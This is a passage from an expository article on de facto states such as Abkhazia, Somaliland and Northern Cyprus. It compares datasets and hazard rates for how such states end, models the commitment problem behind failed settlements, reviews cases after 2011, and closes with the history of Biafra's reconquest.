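# How de facto states end: forcible reintegration, frozen conflict or recognition

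## What a de facto state is and the ways it can end

A de facto state is a territory that has its own working government but that most other countries do not recognize as a state. It typically has a president, a parliament, an army and a tax office, but most maps show it as part of another country. *Four Problems of De Facto State Studies* (Kosienkowski, 2022) gives the examples of Abkhazia (which broke away from Georgia), Northern Cyprus (from Cyprus), Somaliland (from Somalia) and Transnistria (from Moldova). Most such places come out of a war that the separatists won, or at least did not lose.

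Systematic study of de facto states began with the political scientist Scott Pegg, whose 1997 doctoral thesis, *On the margins*, called them almost the inverse of what the scholar Robert Jackson had named "quasi-states". Jackson meant countries with a flag, an ambassador and a seat at the United Nations whose governments may barely reach beyond the capital. Other states guarantee their existence anyway. A de facto state governs its people but has no such guarantee. *The Sustainability and Future of Unrecognized Quasi-States* (Kolstø, 2006), which confusingly uses Jackson's word for the unrecognised kind, points out that the sanctions against absorbing a recognised state are now so strong that even the weakest can count on survival. De facto states, by contrast, do disappear, in several ways.

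### Which entities count

Any count of endings depends on what goes on the list. Florea (2014), in *De Facto States in International Politics (1945–2011)*, introduced a data set of these entities, and with it a definition in seven parts. A de facto state:

1. belongs to a recognised country, or lies under its administration, and is not a colony;
2. seeks some degree of separation from that country, and has declared independence or shown that it wants it, for instance through a referendum;
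3. has military control over a territory, or parts of one, with a permanent population;
4. exists without the approval of the country's government;
5. performs at least basic governance, which means keeping social and political order;
6. lacks international legal sovereignty, that is, general acceptance as a state;
7. has existed for at least 24 months.

The second condition excludes rebels who want to capture the national government or live off a region rather than secede, such as Jonas Savimbi's movement in Angola and the FARC guerrillas in Colombia, both of which held territory. The fourth excludes regions with legal autonomy, such as Quebec, which has its own government under Canada's constitution. The 24-month minimum excludes places such as Crimea, which Russia annexed within days of its declaration of independence in March 2014.

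Pegg's own definition has stricter political requirements but is vaguer about time. The leadership must have risen to power through "some degree of indigenous capacity" and have controlled a specific area for "a significant time", neither of which has a number attached. It must also have popular support, provide government services in that area, and seek full constitutional independence and wide recognition.

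Lancaster University's *The Politics of Unrecognised States*, the page of a research project by the political scientist Nina Caspersen, lists three tests for an unrecognised state: de facto independence for at least two years, recognition by a few states at most, and a formal declaration of independence or a referendum on it. In a later book, Caspersen also required control of at least two-thirds of the claimed territory, including its main city.

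These definitions classify some cases differently. The Sahrawi republic held less than a third of Western Sahara when Kolstø wrote, so it fails Caspersen's two-thirds rule, but control of only part of the territory is enough under Florea's third condition. The scholar Shpend Kursani objects that there is little theoretical reason to expect an entity that controls 60% of the territory it claims to behave differently from one that controls 70%. Northern Iraq under Kurdish rule ran its own affairs between the two Gulf wars without declaring independence. Pegg's requirement of full independence excludes it, while Florea's "some degree of separation" leaves more room to include it. Only Pegg asks whether the leaders rose by their own strength, which makes it doubtful that the Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics, set up in eastern Ukraine in 2014 with Russian help, meet his definition.

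The most awkward criterion is that a de facto state must seek independence. Kosienkowski argues that Transnistria, South Ossetia and Republika Srpska Krajina, the Serb-held part of Croatia, did not really pursue it. Entities like these have wanted to join another state, gain a better status inside the old one, or keep things as they were. They meet the criterion if a declaration of independence is enough, but not if they must intend to become independent. He says that strictly requiring this intention would substantially shorten the standard lists of de facto states.

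He once sent an American journal a paper on thirteen present-day de facto states, and its two reviewers disagreed about which cases qualified. They both accepted only five (Abkhazia, Nagorno-Karabakh, Northern Cyprus, Somaliland and Transnistria), and both rejected Palestine and Western Sahara. One doubted Kosovo and Taiwan. The other accepted those two but rejected Donetsk, Luhansk, Kurdistan and South Ossetia. Because there are so few de facto states, the choice of which to include can change any percentage considerably.

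Some researchers avoid the problem by using a broader category. The data set behind *Territorial Contenders in World Politics* covers political entities that control territory but lack diplomatic recognition as states, whatever they are fighting for. It therefore includes the Islamic State, which does not count as a de facto state because it was not trying to separate a province from Iraq or Syria.

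### Parent state, patron state and recognition

The *parent state* is the recognised country that legally owns the territory; for Abkhazia this is Georgia. The *patron state* is an outside country that protects, arms or funds the separatists, as Turkey does for Northern Cyprus. Many governments trade or talk with de facto states, but according to Sosnowski (2025), in *Państwa de facto*, a patron provides some form of security guarantee that deters the parent state from armed intervention. A policy memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, argues that most de facto states control their territory only as long as a patron backs them, and that even those that arise unaided in a weak country need outside support at some point.

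*Recognition* is the formal acceptance by other states that an entity is a state. Eritrea obtained it in 1993, after a referendum on leaving Ethiopia. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 sets out a well-known test of statehood in international law: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. However, states are not obliged to recognize an entity that passes the test. Sosnowski notes that existing states used their discretion to admit Guinea-Bissau and Bosnia and Herzegovina but not Somaliland.

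Recognition also comes in degrees. Five states recognised Biafra, which fought to leave Nigeria from 1967 to 1970, but it still fell. Taiwan had recognition from 28 states when Kolstø wrote. Governments can also withdraw recognition. *The Diplomacy of State Derecognition* describes how China, Morocco and Serbia have campaigned for other governments to stop recognising Taiwan, the Sahrawi republic and Kosovo respectively. Recognition therefore ends a case only when it is general, and the usual sign of that is United Nations membership.

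Lack of recognition hurts a de facto state's economy even in peaceful years. Kolstø writes that foreign firms hesitate to invest where a contract may be unenforceable abroad, and that they fear losing access to the parent state's larger market. Smuggling flourishes but brings the treasury little revenue.

### Five possible courses

Four things can bring a de facto state to an end, and a fifth possibility is that nothing does.

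| Course | Who governs the territory afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forcible reintegration | The parent state, after a military victory | Croatia overran Krajina in 1995 |
| Peaceful reintegration | The parent state, usually with autonomy for the region | Aceh's separatists made peace with Indonesia in 2005 |
| Annexation | Another state, usually the patron | Russia absorbed Donetsk and Luhansk in 2022 |
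| Recognition | The entity itself, now a state among others | Eritrea in 1993 |
| Continued existence | The entity itself, still without general recognition | Northern Cyprus, which declared independence in 1983 |

Annexation ends a de facto state as a separate entity, whether or not the annexation is lawful. In *Territorial Conflicts on the Territory of the Former Soviet Union*, a legal study, Quénivet holds that Russia's absorption of Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk was unlawful, but that all three have ceased to exist as separate entities. She expected that the region's four remaining de facto states (Abkhazia, South Ossetia, Transnistria and Nagorno-Karabakh) would most likely be absorbed by a patron state too. Azerbaijan, the parent state of Nagorno-Karabakh, has since retaken it by force.

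Sorting a case into one of these rows can take judgement. The island of Anjouan broke away from the Comoros in 1997, and researchers date the end of its de facto independence anywhere from 2000 to 2008. In 2000 its leaders signed an agreement to give up independence. In 2008 Comorian and African Union troops landed and removed the island's president. Anjouan counts as a peaceful return if the end is dated to 2000, and as a return by force if it is dated to 2008.

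The table has no row for "frozen conflict", although journalists often describe it as the fate of a de facto state, because the term describes relations between two sides after large-scale fighting has stopped without a settlement. *The Frozen Conflict Dataset* (Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues) defines a conflict as frozen when there is no stable peace, core issues remain unresolved, and the threat of renewed violence looms. Many of its cases, such as India and Pakistan, involve no de facto state.

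A frozen conflict can also outlast a de facto state or end before it does. The Bosnian Serb republic ceased to be a de facto state in 1995, when the Dayton agreement made it a unit within Bosnia and Herzegovina. Klosek and colleagues date the start of its frozen conflict with Bosnia to that same year and list it as still running in 2011. They also list the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict, frozen since 1994, as unresolved in 2011. Full-scale war returned there in 2020, and the de facto state ceased to exist three years later. A frozen conflict is thus a condition in which a de facto state may exist for decades, and any of the four endings can follow it.

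### Hazard rates and censored cases

It is hard to say how long de facto states last because some still exist, so their full lifespans are unknown. Survival analysis, the statistics of lifespans, can deal with this problem, and a made-up example shows how it works.

Suppose ten de facto states began in the same year. Five of them end, in their third, fourth, fifth, eighth and tenth years. The other five still exist after twenty years, when the data stop. These five are *censored cases*, meaning that their lifespan is unknown except that it exceeds twenty years.

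The five known lifespans average (3 + 4 + 5 + 8 + 10) ÷ 5 = 6 years, which is far too low as a typical figure because half the group has already lasted more than three times as long. Counting the survivors as if they had ended in year twenty raises the average to 13 years, which is still too low.

The *hazard rate* avoids this problem by measuring the share of entities still in existence that end within the next year. In the third year one of ten ends, a hazard of 10%. In the fourth, one of the remaining nine ends, a hazard of 11%. The average over the whole period is the number of endings divided by the total number of years the entities existed during it. The five that ended contribute 30 years and the five survivors 100, so there were five endings in 130 entity-years, or about 3.8% a year. The censored cases count only for the years they are known to have survived.

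Because of the 24-month rule, the list excludes entities that collapsed in their first two years, so none of the ten on it could have ended in that period. Leaving out those 20 entity-years gives a rate of five endings in 110 entity-years, or about 4.5% a year. If that rate were constant, an entity that had survived two years would last another 22 years on average, but this estimate does not apply to newly declared entities.

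But the rate in the example is not constant, because all five endings fall in the first ten years and none in the second ten. De facto states may become stronger with age, as they build armies and schools, or some may have been strong from the start and the weak ones ended first. Both explanations fit the ten lifespans equally well, but they have different implications for a young entity that has just survived a bad year.

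The hazard can also be calculated separately for each type of ending. If three of the five endings were reconquests, one an agreement and one a recognition, the yearly hazards are about 2.7%, 0.9% and 0.9%. A *competing risks model* estimates these separate rates from real data and allows for a factor, such as a patron's troops, that lowers one rate while raising another.

### Why a deal that both sides prefer can fail

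Kolstø calls autonomy inside the parent state the outcome that the international community prefers, but this seemingly obvious compromise often fails. The main theoretical explanation is the *commitment problem*, in which one side cannot trust the other to keep a bargain once power has shifted.

Suppose a territory is worth 100 points to whoever controls it. If war resumes, the government has a 60% chance of winning all of it and the separatists have a 40% chance. Each side would also lose 15 points from the fighting. The government can therefore expect 60 − 15 = 45 from war, and the separatists 40 − 15 = 25. Both would prefer any division that gives the government more than 45 and the separatists more than 25. Political scientists call this set of deals the bargaining range (Powell 2006). An autonomy agreement worth 60 to the government and 40 to the separatists is well within it.

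*Exploitation and Civil War Settlements*, from the teaching site Game Theory 101, explains that one side usually has to lay down its arms at the end of a civil war. Once the separatists have disarmed, the government might have, say, a 95% chance of winning a new war, and fighting would take only 5 points from each side. The government could then expect 95 − 5 = 90 points from breaking the agreement, against 60 from honouring it.

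| | Government | Separatists |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 45 | 25 |
| Autonomy, and the government keeps its word | 60 | 40 |
| Autonomy, and the government breaks its word after disarmament | 90 | 0 |

The separatists can foresee that signing will bring them nothing in the end, while fighting brings them 25, so they fight. The government is also worse off because it cannot bind itself, ending up with 45 when it could have had 60. A more generous offer does not help, because the government could withdraw a promise of 50 points as easily as a promise of 40.

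Changing the incentives after disarmament helps. If an outside power could impose a penalty of more than 30 points on the government for breaking its promise, the government would gain less than 60 points from cheating, and the deal would hold. Partial disarmament can also work. If the separatists keep enough weapons that a new war would again reduce the government's payoff by 15 points, the government has no reason to cheat until its chance of victory passes 75%. *Civil War Termination* (2013) uses this point to explain why wars between countries are easier to settle, since both sides still have their armies afterward.

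Power can also shift without disarmament. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) builds a model in which the state's strength fluctuates. A government that offers autonomy while it is weak will want to withdraw it when it recovers, and the rebels know this. In the example above, an oil boom that raised the government's chance of winning from 60% to 90% would make war worth 75 to it, more than the 60 it gets from autonomy, even if the separatists had kept all their weapons. Fearon finds the problem worse where the central government has a lasting interest in expanding into the region, and where either side can earn money during the conflict, for example from contraband.

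The commitment problem explains why settlements are hard to reach, but it does not rule them out. Game Theory 101 concludes from it that civil wars rarely end in negotiated settlement. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* concedes that protracted conflicts often do end that way, and calls this a difficulty for explanations based on commitment problems. In Aceh, the separatists did disband their troops. The commitment problem does not explain what made the successful settlements credible.

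It also leaves out an option that matters more to de facto states than to most rebels. Separatists who already hold their territory can stop fighting, keep their army and sign nothing. If a ceasefire line gives them 35 points and the government 50, both do better than in a war, and the separatists do far better than under an agreement they expect the government to break. Together the two sides get 15 points less than they would from a deal that both kept, because they lack the trust to make one.

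## How often de facto states end, and in which way

Separatists who keep their army and sign no agreement can remain in that position for decades, and about half of the known de facto states have done so. Florea identified 34 of them between 1945 and 2011. Parent states retook six by force and recovered six by agreement, and four became recognised states. The other 18 still existed in 2011.

### Florea's sixteen endings

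| De facto state | Parent state | Ended | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katanga | Congo | 1963 | Force |
| Biafra | Nigeria | 1970 | Force |
| Republika Srpska Krajina | Croatia | 1995 | Force |
| Chechnya | Russia | 1999–2000 | Force |
| Anjouan | Comoros | 2008 | Force |
| Tamil Eelam | Sri Lanka | 2009 | Force |
| Rwenzururu | Uganda | 1982 | Agreement |
| Gagauzia | Moldova | 1994 | Agreement |
| Bougainville | Papua New Guinea | 1997–2001 | Agreement |
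| Eastern Slavonia | Croatia | 1998 | Agreement |
| Ajaria | Georgia | 2004 | Agreement |
| Aceh | Indonesia | 2005 | Agreement |
| Eritrea | Ethiopia | 1993 | Statehood |
| East Timor | Indonesia | 2002 | Statehood |
| Kosovo | Serbia | 2008 | Statehood |
| South Sudan | Sudan | 2011 | Statehood |

The years are those of the events that ended each case. Chechnya has a range because Russia invaded in 1999 and took the capital in 2000, and Bougainville has one because it had a truce in 1997 and a peace agreement in 2001. "Agreement" is a loose label for Ajaria, whose leader fled in May 2004 under pressure from Georgia's new government. Georgia recovered the region without a war, but also without a negotiated settlement like the one in Aceh.

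There were 16 endings over the 780 state-years that the 34 cases existed, a crude hazard rate of about 2.1% a year. The rate was 0.8% a year each for reintegration by force and reintegration by agreement, and 0.5% for statehood.

If the rate were constant, about 19% of de facto states would end within ten years (7% by force, 7% by agreement and 5% through statehood) and 46% within thirty years (17%, 17% and 12%). A de facto state would therefore have slightly better than even odds of still being one thirty years later.

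Sixteen endings are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for counts of rare events puts the true yearly rate between about 1.2% and 3.3%, and the chance of ending within thirty years between 30% and 63%. No case on the list ended in annexation, but a true annexation rate of up to about 0.4% a year would be consistent with seeing none in 780 years.

Florea also reports a median survival of 345 months, or just under 29 years, the age by which half of de facto states would have ended, taking into account those that still survive. The sixteen that had ended lasted a median of little more than a decade. If de facto states ended at a constant rate of 2.1% a year, the median would be about 34 years, five years more than his figure. One reason may be that a disproportionate share of endings come early, while a few very old cases add many uneventful years to the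 total. Taiwan, counted from 1949, contributes 62 of the 780 years, and South Sudan 55.

### Why a broader list has a higher rate

Kenwick and Lemke (2022), in *International Influences on the Survival of Territorial Non-state Actors*, followed 145 territorial contenders in the developing world from 1948 to 2010. This category is broader than de facto states because contenders need not want independence. Host states took back 50 by force and 43 peacefully, and 27 still existed in 2010. The other 25 became either sovereign states or part of another contender.

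The percentages printed beside these counts (34.24%, 29.45% and 18.49%) match a total of 146 cases, not 145, but a difference of one case barely changes the rates.

The contenders returned to their host states 93 times in 1,750 contender-years, or 5.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year for the twelve returns on Florea's list. Counting every kind of ending, the rates are 6.7% and 2.1%. Either way, the contenders' rate is a little over three times as high.

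Much of this comes from what counts as a contender. Kenwick and Lemke searched the histories of each sovereign state for instances where someone else controlled part of its territory. Evidence of control could be that a group had driven out the state's officials, that it taxed people and provided services in the state's place, or that the state had to invade to get the territory back. By this standard Somaliland is a contender, but so are India's Naxalites (Maoist rebels), a series of rebel groups in Chad, and the Bantustans, the nominally independent homelands that South Africa created under apartheid. Many such groups want to overthrow the government or merely to live off a region, so they have less reason than a separatist government to build institutions and stay behind a ceasefire line.

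The other large difference is that Florea counts only states that lasted at least 24 months, while Kenwick and Lemke's criteria mention no minimum lifespan. A third list, Kursani's dataset of "contested states" from 1945 to 2017, helps to measure the effect of this threshold. *The reader's guide to the dataset (and codebook)* describes his coding rules, which require a claim to independence, as most scholars of de facto states do, but set no 24-month minimum. Of his 30 cases, which cover 422 case-years, ten ended in violent reintegration, six in peaceful reintegration and two in United Nations membership, while twelve still existed at the end of 2017. The 18 endings amount to about 4.3% a year, twice Florea's rate.

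Five of those 18 would fail the 24-month test:

- the Kurdish republic of Mahabad in Iran, which lasted a year;
- Hyderabad, which India annexed in 1948 after thirteen months;
- the South Moluccas, which Indonesia retook in 1950 within months of its own admission to the United Nations;
- South Kasai in Congo, which fell just short of two years;
- the Croat republic of Herzeg-Bosnia, which lasted twenty months.

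Without these five cases, Kursani's rate falls to 3.2%, which closes about half of the gap with Florea. The rest of the gap comes from differences in which long-lived cases each list includes and when it starts counting them. For example, Florea counts Eritrea from 1964, while Kursani counts it only from 1977, when its main rebel movement held a congress that called for independence. The earlier date adds thirteen years without an ending, which lowers Florea's rate.

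The two-year threshold cannot explain all of the gap between Florea's figure and Kenwick and Lemke's. To lower their 5.3% to his 1.5%, about 68 of their 93 reintegrations would need to have happened within two years of the contender's appearance. That is hard to believe, since their contenders lasted twelve years on average.

| Data set | Cases | Ended | Years of existence | Yearly rate | Ended within 10 years | Ended within 30 years |
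|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florea, 1945–2011 | 34 | 16 | 780 | 2.1% | 19% | 46% |
| Kursani, 1945–2017 | 30 | 18 | 422 | 4.3% | 35% | 73% |
| Kenwick and Lemke, 1948–2010 | 145 | 118 | 1,750 | 6.7% | 50% | 88% |

The last two columns assume a constant rate, which probably overstates the thirty-year figures, especially for the lists that include short-lived entities.

Published survival rates also rest on different definitions of survival. Florea treats statehood as one way for a de facto state to end. Kenwick and Lemke treat it as censoring, so a contender that becomes a state leaves the sample without being counted as an ending. Kursani codes joining the United Nations as survival, in the same category as continuing unrecognised. Eritrea is therefore an ending in Florea's data and a survivor in Kursani's, and it would be censored under Kenwick and Lemke's rules. Kursani also warns that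 he was the only coder, though he checked his coding two or three times.

Florea's rate is the better starting point for an entity that has already lasted two years and runs something like a government. Kenwick and Lemke's rate is closer for a territory that rebels seized last month, though it may still be too low.

### Changes in the rate over time

A single average for 1945 to 2011 also hides a rise in the hazard after 1991. Only three of Florea's sixteen endings came before 1991. The cases that ended later and the 18 survivors account for at most about 500 state-years between 1991 and 2011, so about 280 of his 780 state-years must come from earlier decades. That makes the hazard about 1% a year before 1991 and 2.6% afterwards.

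Kursani's list has the opposite trend, with the rate of endings falling from about 9% a year before 1991 to about 3% since. Eight of his 18 endings came before 1991, in about 90 years of combined existence, and ten came in roughly 310 years since. The early rate is high because his list includes entities that arose as colonial rule ended and that new governments quickly suppressed, such as Hyderabad and South Kasai. Florea's list has more long separatist struggles in its early years. Whether de facto states became more or less durable after the Cold War therefore depends on which list is used.

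The end of the Cold War changed where de facto states arise. Mylonas (2019), in *The Geopolitics of De Facto States*, mapped their parent states using mostly Florea's data. He found none inside NATO or the Warsaw Pact during the Cold War, and argues that each superpower had an interest in protecting its allies from outside meddling. Almost all Cold War cases were in Africa and East Asia, often connected with decolonisation. After 1990 most new de facto states appeared in the former Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Every case of general recognition he counts also dates from after the Cold War.

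Territorial contenders seem to have ended sooner in the past. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing Lemke's book on contenders since 1810, reports that the norm of sovereignty after 1945 appears to have lowered their death rates, and by more than those of recognised states. Similarly, Kenwick and Lemke note that hosts have conquered nearly half of all contenders in the underlying data, which go back before 1945, compared with about a third in their own postwar sample. Nineteenth-century rates are therefore a poor guide to the present, and the rates from 1945 to 2011 may be too.

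### Cases that could go in another column

Florea's total depends on judgements about particular cases, and at least four are open to question.

He treats South Sudan as a single spell from 1956 to 2011. But southern rebels signed a peace agreement with the Sudanese government in Addis Ababa in 1972 in exchange for autonomy. They went back to war in 1983, when the government was dismantling that autonomy. This looks like one de facto state that rejoined Sudan by agreement, followed eleven years later by a new one. Counting them separately would add one ending by agreement to the list and remove eleven state-years.

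Kosovo is the most disputed of the four cases of statehood. It declared independence from Serbia in February 2008, and Florea ends the case that year. But Serbia, Russia and China do not recognise it, and it is not a member of the United Nations. Mylonas counts it among 25 de facto states that still existed in 2019 and lists only Eritrea, East Timor and South Sudan as recognised. Kursani's data set begins its record of Kosovo in 2008, the year Florea's ends. He starts there because NATO and the United Nations controlled the territory between 1999 and 2008, so its own institutions did not yet govern it.

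Florea lists Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serb entity, as a survivor, although his definition excludes regions with legal autonomy and Republika Srpska has had such autonomy since the Dayton agreement. Kursani codes it as a peaceful reintegration in 1995. The same objection applies to Iraqi Kurdistan, which Iraq's 2005 constitution recognises as a federal region.

The fourth case is Anjouan, which moves from force to agreement if its end is dated to 2000.

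| Coding | By force | By agreement | Statehood | State-years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florea's own | 6 | 6 | 4 | 780 | 2.1% |
| South Sudan as two spells | 6 | 7 | 4 | 769 | 2.2% |
| Kosovo still a de facto state | 6 | 6 | 3 | 783 | 1.9% |
| Republika Srpska ended in 1995 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 764 | 2.2% |
| Anjouan ended in 2000 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 772 | 2.1% |
| All four changes | 5 | 9 | 3 | 748 | 2.3% |

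Recoding the doubtful cases barely changes the overall rate, which is sixteen or seventeen endings in about 750 years, but it changes the mix of endings a good deal. In Florea's coding, force and agreement are equally common. With all four changes, agreement is nearly twice as common as force and three times as common as statehood. Claims about how often de facto states end are therefore more reliable than claims about which ending is most likely.

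### The 18 survivors since 2011

The years since Florea's data ended provide a test of his rate. At 2.1% a year, 18 de facto states should produce about 4.5 endings in the fourteen years from 2012 to the end of 2025. One or two of these would be by force, one or two by agreement and one through statehood.

Twelve of the survivors have governments and borders clear enough to follow one by one.

| De facto state | Parent state | Notable change since 2011 | Ended by the start of 2026? |
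|---|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Azerbaijan | Azerbaijan retook it in September 2023 | Yes, by force |
| Palestine | Israel | Britain, France and others recognised it in September 2025 | Depends on the test of statehood |
| Republika Srpska | Bosnia and Herzegovina | Remained a self-governing part of Bosnia | Arguably in 1995 |
| Iraqi Kurdistan | Iraq | Voted for independence in 2017, then lost the city of Kirkuk | No, though autonomous under Iraqi law |
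| Abkhazia | Georgia | Signed a treaty of alliance with Russia in 2014 | No |
| South Ossetia | Georgia | Dropped a planned referendum on joining Russia in 2022 | No |
| Transnistria | Moldova | Lost its supply of Russian gas through Ukraine in January 2025 | No |
| Northern Cyprus | Cyprus | Reunification talks collapsed in 2017 | No |
| Taiwan | China | Only 12 states still recognised it by 2024 | No |
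| Somaliland | Somalia | Lost the town of Las Anod in 2023; Israel recognised it in December 2025 | No |
| Puntland | Somalia | Withdrew its recognition of Somalia's federal government in 2024 | No |
| Western Sahara | Morocco | The ceasefire with Morocco broke down in 2020 | No |

The other six are harder to classify. They are mostly regions of Southeast Asia where separatist movements have held part of the territory for decades, and it is often unclear who governs a given village. Outcomes in such regions have varied. In Myanmar, the Karen and Kachin movements gained ground after the military coup of 2021. In the southern Philippines, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its leaders took charge of a new autonomous region in 2019. That counts as a return by agreement if the camps and villages the Front controlled amounted to a de facto state.

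Nagorno-Karabakh is the only undisputed ending among the 18. If each survivor had a 2.1% chance of ending each year, independently of the others, the chance of at most one ending in fourteen years would be about 4%. The chance would be about 13% for two or fewer endings and about 30% for three or fewer. The old rate therefore looks too high for this group, though it could still be right if Mindanao and Palestine also count as endings.

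The shortfall has two plausible explanations. The 18 survivors had already outlasted the years in which weak entities usually fall, so their yearly risk of ending should be lower than an average that includes Katanga and Biafra. Under a strict definition, some of them may also have stopped being de facto states before the test began. Republika Srpska and Iraqi Kurdistan had legal autonomy by 2011, so neither could return to the parent state by agreement as Aceh did. Adding 2012 to 2025 to the earlier record gives 17 endings in roughly 1,030 state-years, or about 1.7% a year.

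### Whether Palestine now counts as a state

Palestine declared independence in 1988, but its government gained control of some territory only in the mid-1990s. In September 2025 Britain, France, Canada, Australia and several other countries recognised it, bringing the total to 157 of the 193 UN members. The United States is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does not recognise it.

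Florea's sixth condition is that a de facto state lacks international legal sovereignty, which it can acquire through recognition. He coded Kosovo, which about fifty states had recognised by the end of 2008, as having achieved statehood. He still coded Palestine as a de facto state in 2011, when about two-thirds of the world's states recognised it. The difference can be explained by which countries recognised each one, rather than how many. Three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Britain and France) recognised Kosovo, while only two (Russia and China) recognised Palestine.

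Since September 2025, Palestine has had the support of four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so it passes any test that requires a majority of them. It also has three times as many recognitions as Kosovo had when Florea coded that case as ended. Coding Palestine consistently with Kosovo therefore adds one more ending through statehood, in 2025, and raises the count for the 18 survivors to two.

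The argument against counting Palestine as a state is that it is not a member of the United Nations. It has been a non-member observer state since 2012, and the United States vetoed its full membership in April 2024. If UN membership is the test, Palestine and Kosovo are both still de facto states, and Florea's four cases of statehood become three. One can defensibly count both Palestine and Kosovo as states, or neither.

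If Palestine is counted as a state, it also shows that a state can have legal standing with little control over its territory. At the height of its power in 2000, the Palestinian Authority had full civil and security control over only about 18% of the West Bank. The 2025 recognitions came during a war in which Israel occupied much of Gaza, and they did not give the Palestinian government control of any new territory. In Eritrea, by contrast, the separatists won the war and held the whole territory two years before other states recognised it.

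### De facto states that arose after 2011

A complete count must also include de facto states that emerged after Florea's data ended. The clearest examples are the Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics, which declared independence from Ukraine in spring 2014 and passed the 24-month threshold in 2016. Russia annexed both in September 2022, after they had existed for a combined total of about 17 state-years. None of Florea's 34 cases ended this way in 780 state-years.

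Those two annexations would bring the number of endings since 2011 to three, or to five with Palestine and Mindanao. Five is close to what the old rate predicts, since the newcomers add little to the expected number. But the agreement is partly luck, and the mix of endings is different. Based on the old record, we would expect no annexations, but two of the three undisputed endings since 2011 were annexations. These two are also closer to one event than to two, because Russia absorbed both republics on the same day in the same war.

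Other candidates fail at least one of Florea's conditions. Tuareg rebels in northern Mali declared an independent state called Azawad in April 2012, but Islamist groups drove them out of its main towns within months, so the 24-month rule excludes it. The Islamic State held territory for more than three years but also falls outside Florea's definition. Kursani counts it as a contested state that ended in violent reintegration in 2017.

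Southern Yemen is a less clear case. The Southern Transitional Council, which wants to restore the separate South Yemen that existed until 1990, took the city of Aden from the government in 2019. It joined the national leadership in 2022 but kept its own forces. In January 2026, Yemeni forces with Saudi support drove it out. If the council counts as a de facto state, it is another that ended by force, after six years.

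A new de facto state may be forming in western Myanmar. The Arakan Army, a rebel movement, has taken most of Rakhine State from the military since late 2023 and now administers that territory. It demands a large degree of self-rule, which may satisfy Florea's condition that a de facto state seek some separation, and by early 2026 it had controlled a large area for more than two years.

No published data set yet covers all these events. The De Facto State Research Unit in Estonia has a public data set, but it covers only 1945 to 2017, so it misses the annexations of 2022 and the fall of Nagorno-Karabakh. Mylonas's figure of 25 surviving de facto states dates from early 2019 and has the same gap. The three recent cases that most clearly meet Florea's conditions all ended after those counts closed, each through the military action of a recognised state.

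## How a parent state retakes the territory by force

The final offensive is often the shortest part of a forcible reintegration. Croatia overran most of Republika Srpska Krajina in four days in August 1995, after more than three years of preparation. Reconquests differ in their details, but most of them involve the same steps:

1. The parent state builds an army strong enough to win, usually with foreign weapons or training.
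2. It cuts the territory off from the ports, roads and airfields that bring in supplies.
3. Foreign governments help the parent state, or decide not to stop it.
4. The separatists quarrel among themselves or lose their income.
5. The front breaks.
6. The separatist government collapses, sometimes within days.

These steps can overlap or come in a different order. Nigeria, for example, built most of its army while it was already fighting Biafra.

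The collapse can be so quick because a de facto state has to hold territory to be a state, whereas guerrillas can abandon a town and return a year later. In *The Secession of Katanga, 1960–1963* and a companion chapter on Biafra, Thomas and Falola (2020) argue that the leaders of both places wanted foreign recognition and therefore needed a capital, ministries and a regular army. That committed them to a conventional war against a better-armed opponent. Biafra's leader rejected a general turn to guerrilla warfare because it would have meant admitting that Biafra no longer existed as a formal state.

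### Biafra, 1967–1970

Biafra was the Eastern Region of Nigeria, home to most of the country's Igbo people and much of its oil. Two military coups in 1966 destroyed trust between the regions, and mobs in the north then attacked Igbos living there. Estimates of the dead range from 3,000 to 10,000, and between 500,000 and two million people fled. In January 1967 the federal leader, Yakubu Gowon, and the Eastern Region's military governor, Odumegwu Ojukwu, agreed at Aburi, Ghana, on a much looser union, but the federal government later rejected the agreement as unworkable. It planned instead to divide Nigeria into smaller states, which would have removed the oil fields from the Eastern government's control. The region declared independence at the end of May.

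Nigeria attacked on 6 July, five weeks after Biafra declared independence. Its army had fewer than 9,000 soldiers, and the government expected a short police action. In August a Biafran column of more than a hundred vehicles crossed the Niger and took the neighbouring Mid-West region with almost no fighting, because officers there mutinied in support of Biafra. Federal troops stopped the column at Ore, on the road to Lagos, and had retaken the region by 22 September. Biafra never again had the resources for an attack on that scale.

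Nigeria's most effective operations were on the coast. It seized the oil terminal at Bonny in the first weeks of the war and the port of Calabar in October 1967. By the end of the year it had closed the last land route to Cameroon. Port Harcourt, which had Biafra's best refinery, fell on 19 May 1968, and from then on Biafra could get supplies only by air. Oil from the captured coast also helped to pay for the war. Nigeria's oil output fell to about a third of its pre-war level in 1968 but exceeded the pre-war level in 1969.

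The blockade covered food as well as weapons. Churches and the Red Cross flew in relief at night, using the same airstrip at Uli as the arms flights, but they could carry only a fraction of what the population needed. In June 1969 a Nigerian fighter shot down a Red Cross plane, and the Red Cross suspended its flights. Nobody counted the dead, and estimates of civilian deaths, most of them from hunger and disease, range from about half a million to three million.

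Photographs of starving children brought Biafra much sympathy abroad, but only five governments recognised it. Tanzania did so in April 1968, Gabon, the Ivory Coast and Zambia followed in May, and Haiti did so later. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, hoped recognition would give the Biafrans more leverage in peace talks, and Zambia's president had much the same aim. Neither endorsed secession as such. The Organization of African Unity, whose charter protected its members' borders, treated the war as Nigeria's internal affair. Several members, such as Sudan and Ethiopia, faced separatists of their own.

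The larger powers mostly armed Nigeria rather than Biafra. Britain sold Nigeria small arms, anti-aircraft guns and light armoured cars. When Britain refused to sell aircraft, the Soviet Union supplied them. Each government feared losing influence and access to oil to the other. By 1970 Nigeria had well over 100,000 soldiers, while Biafra had 30,000 to 40,000 at its strongest.

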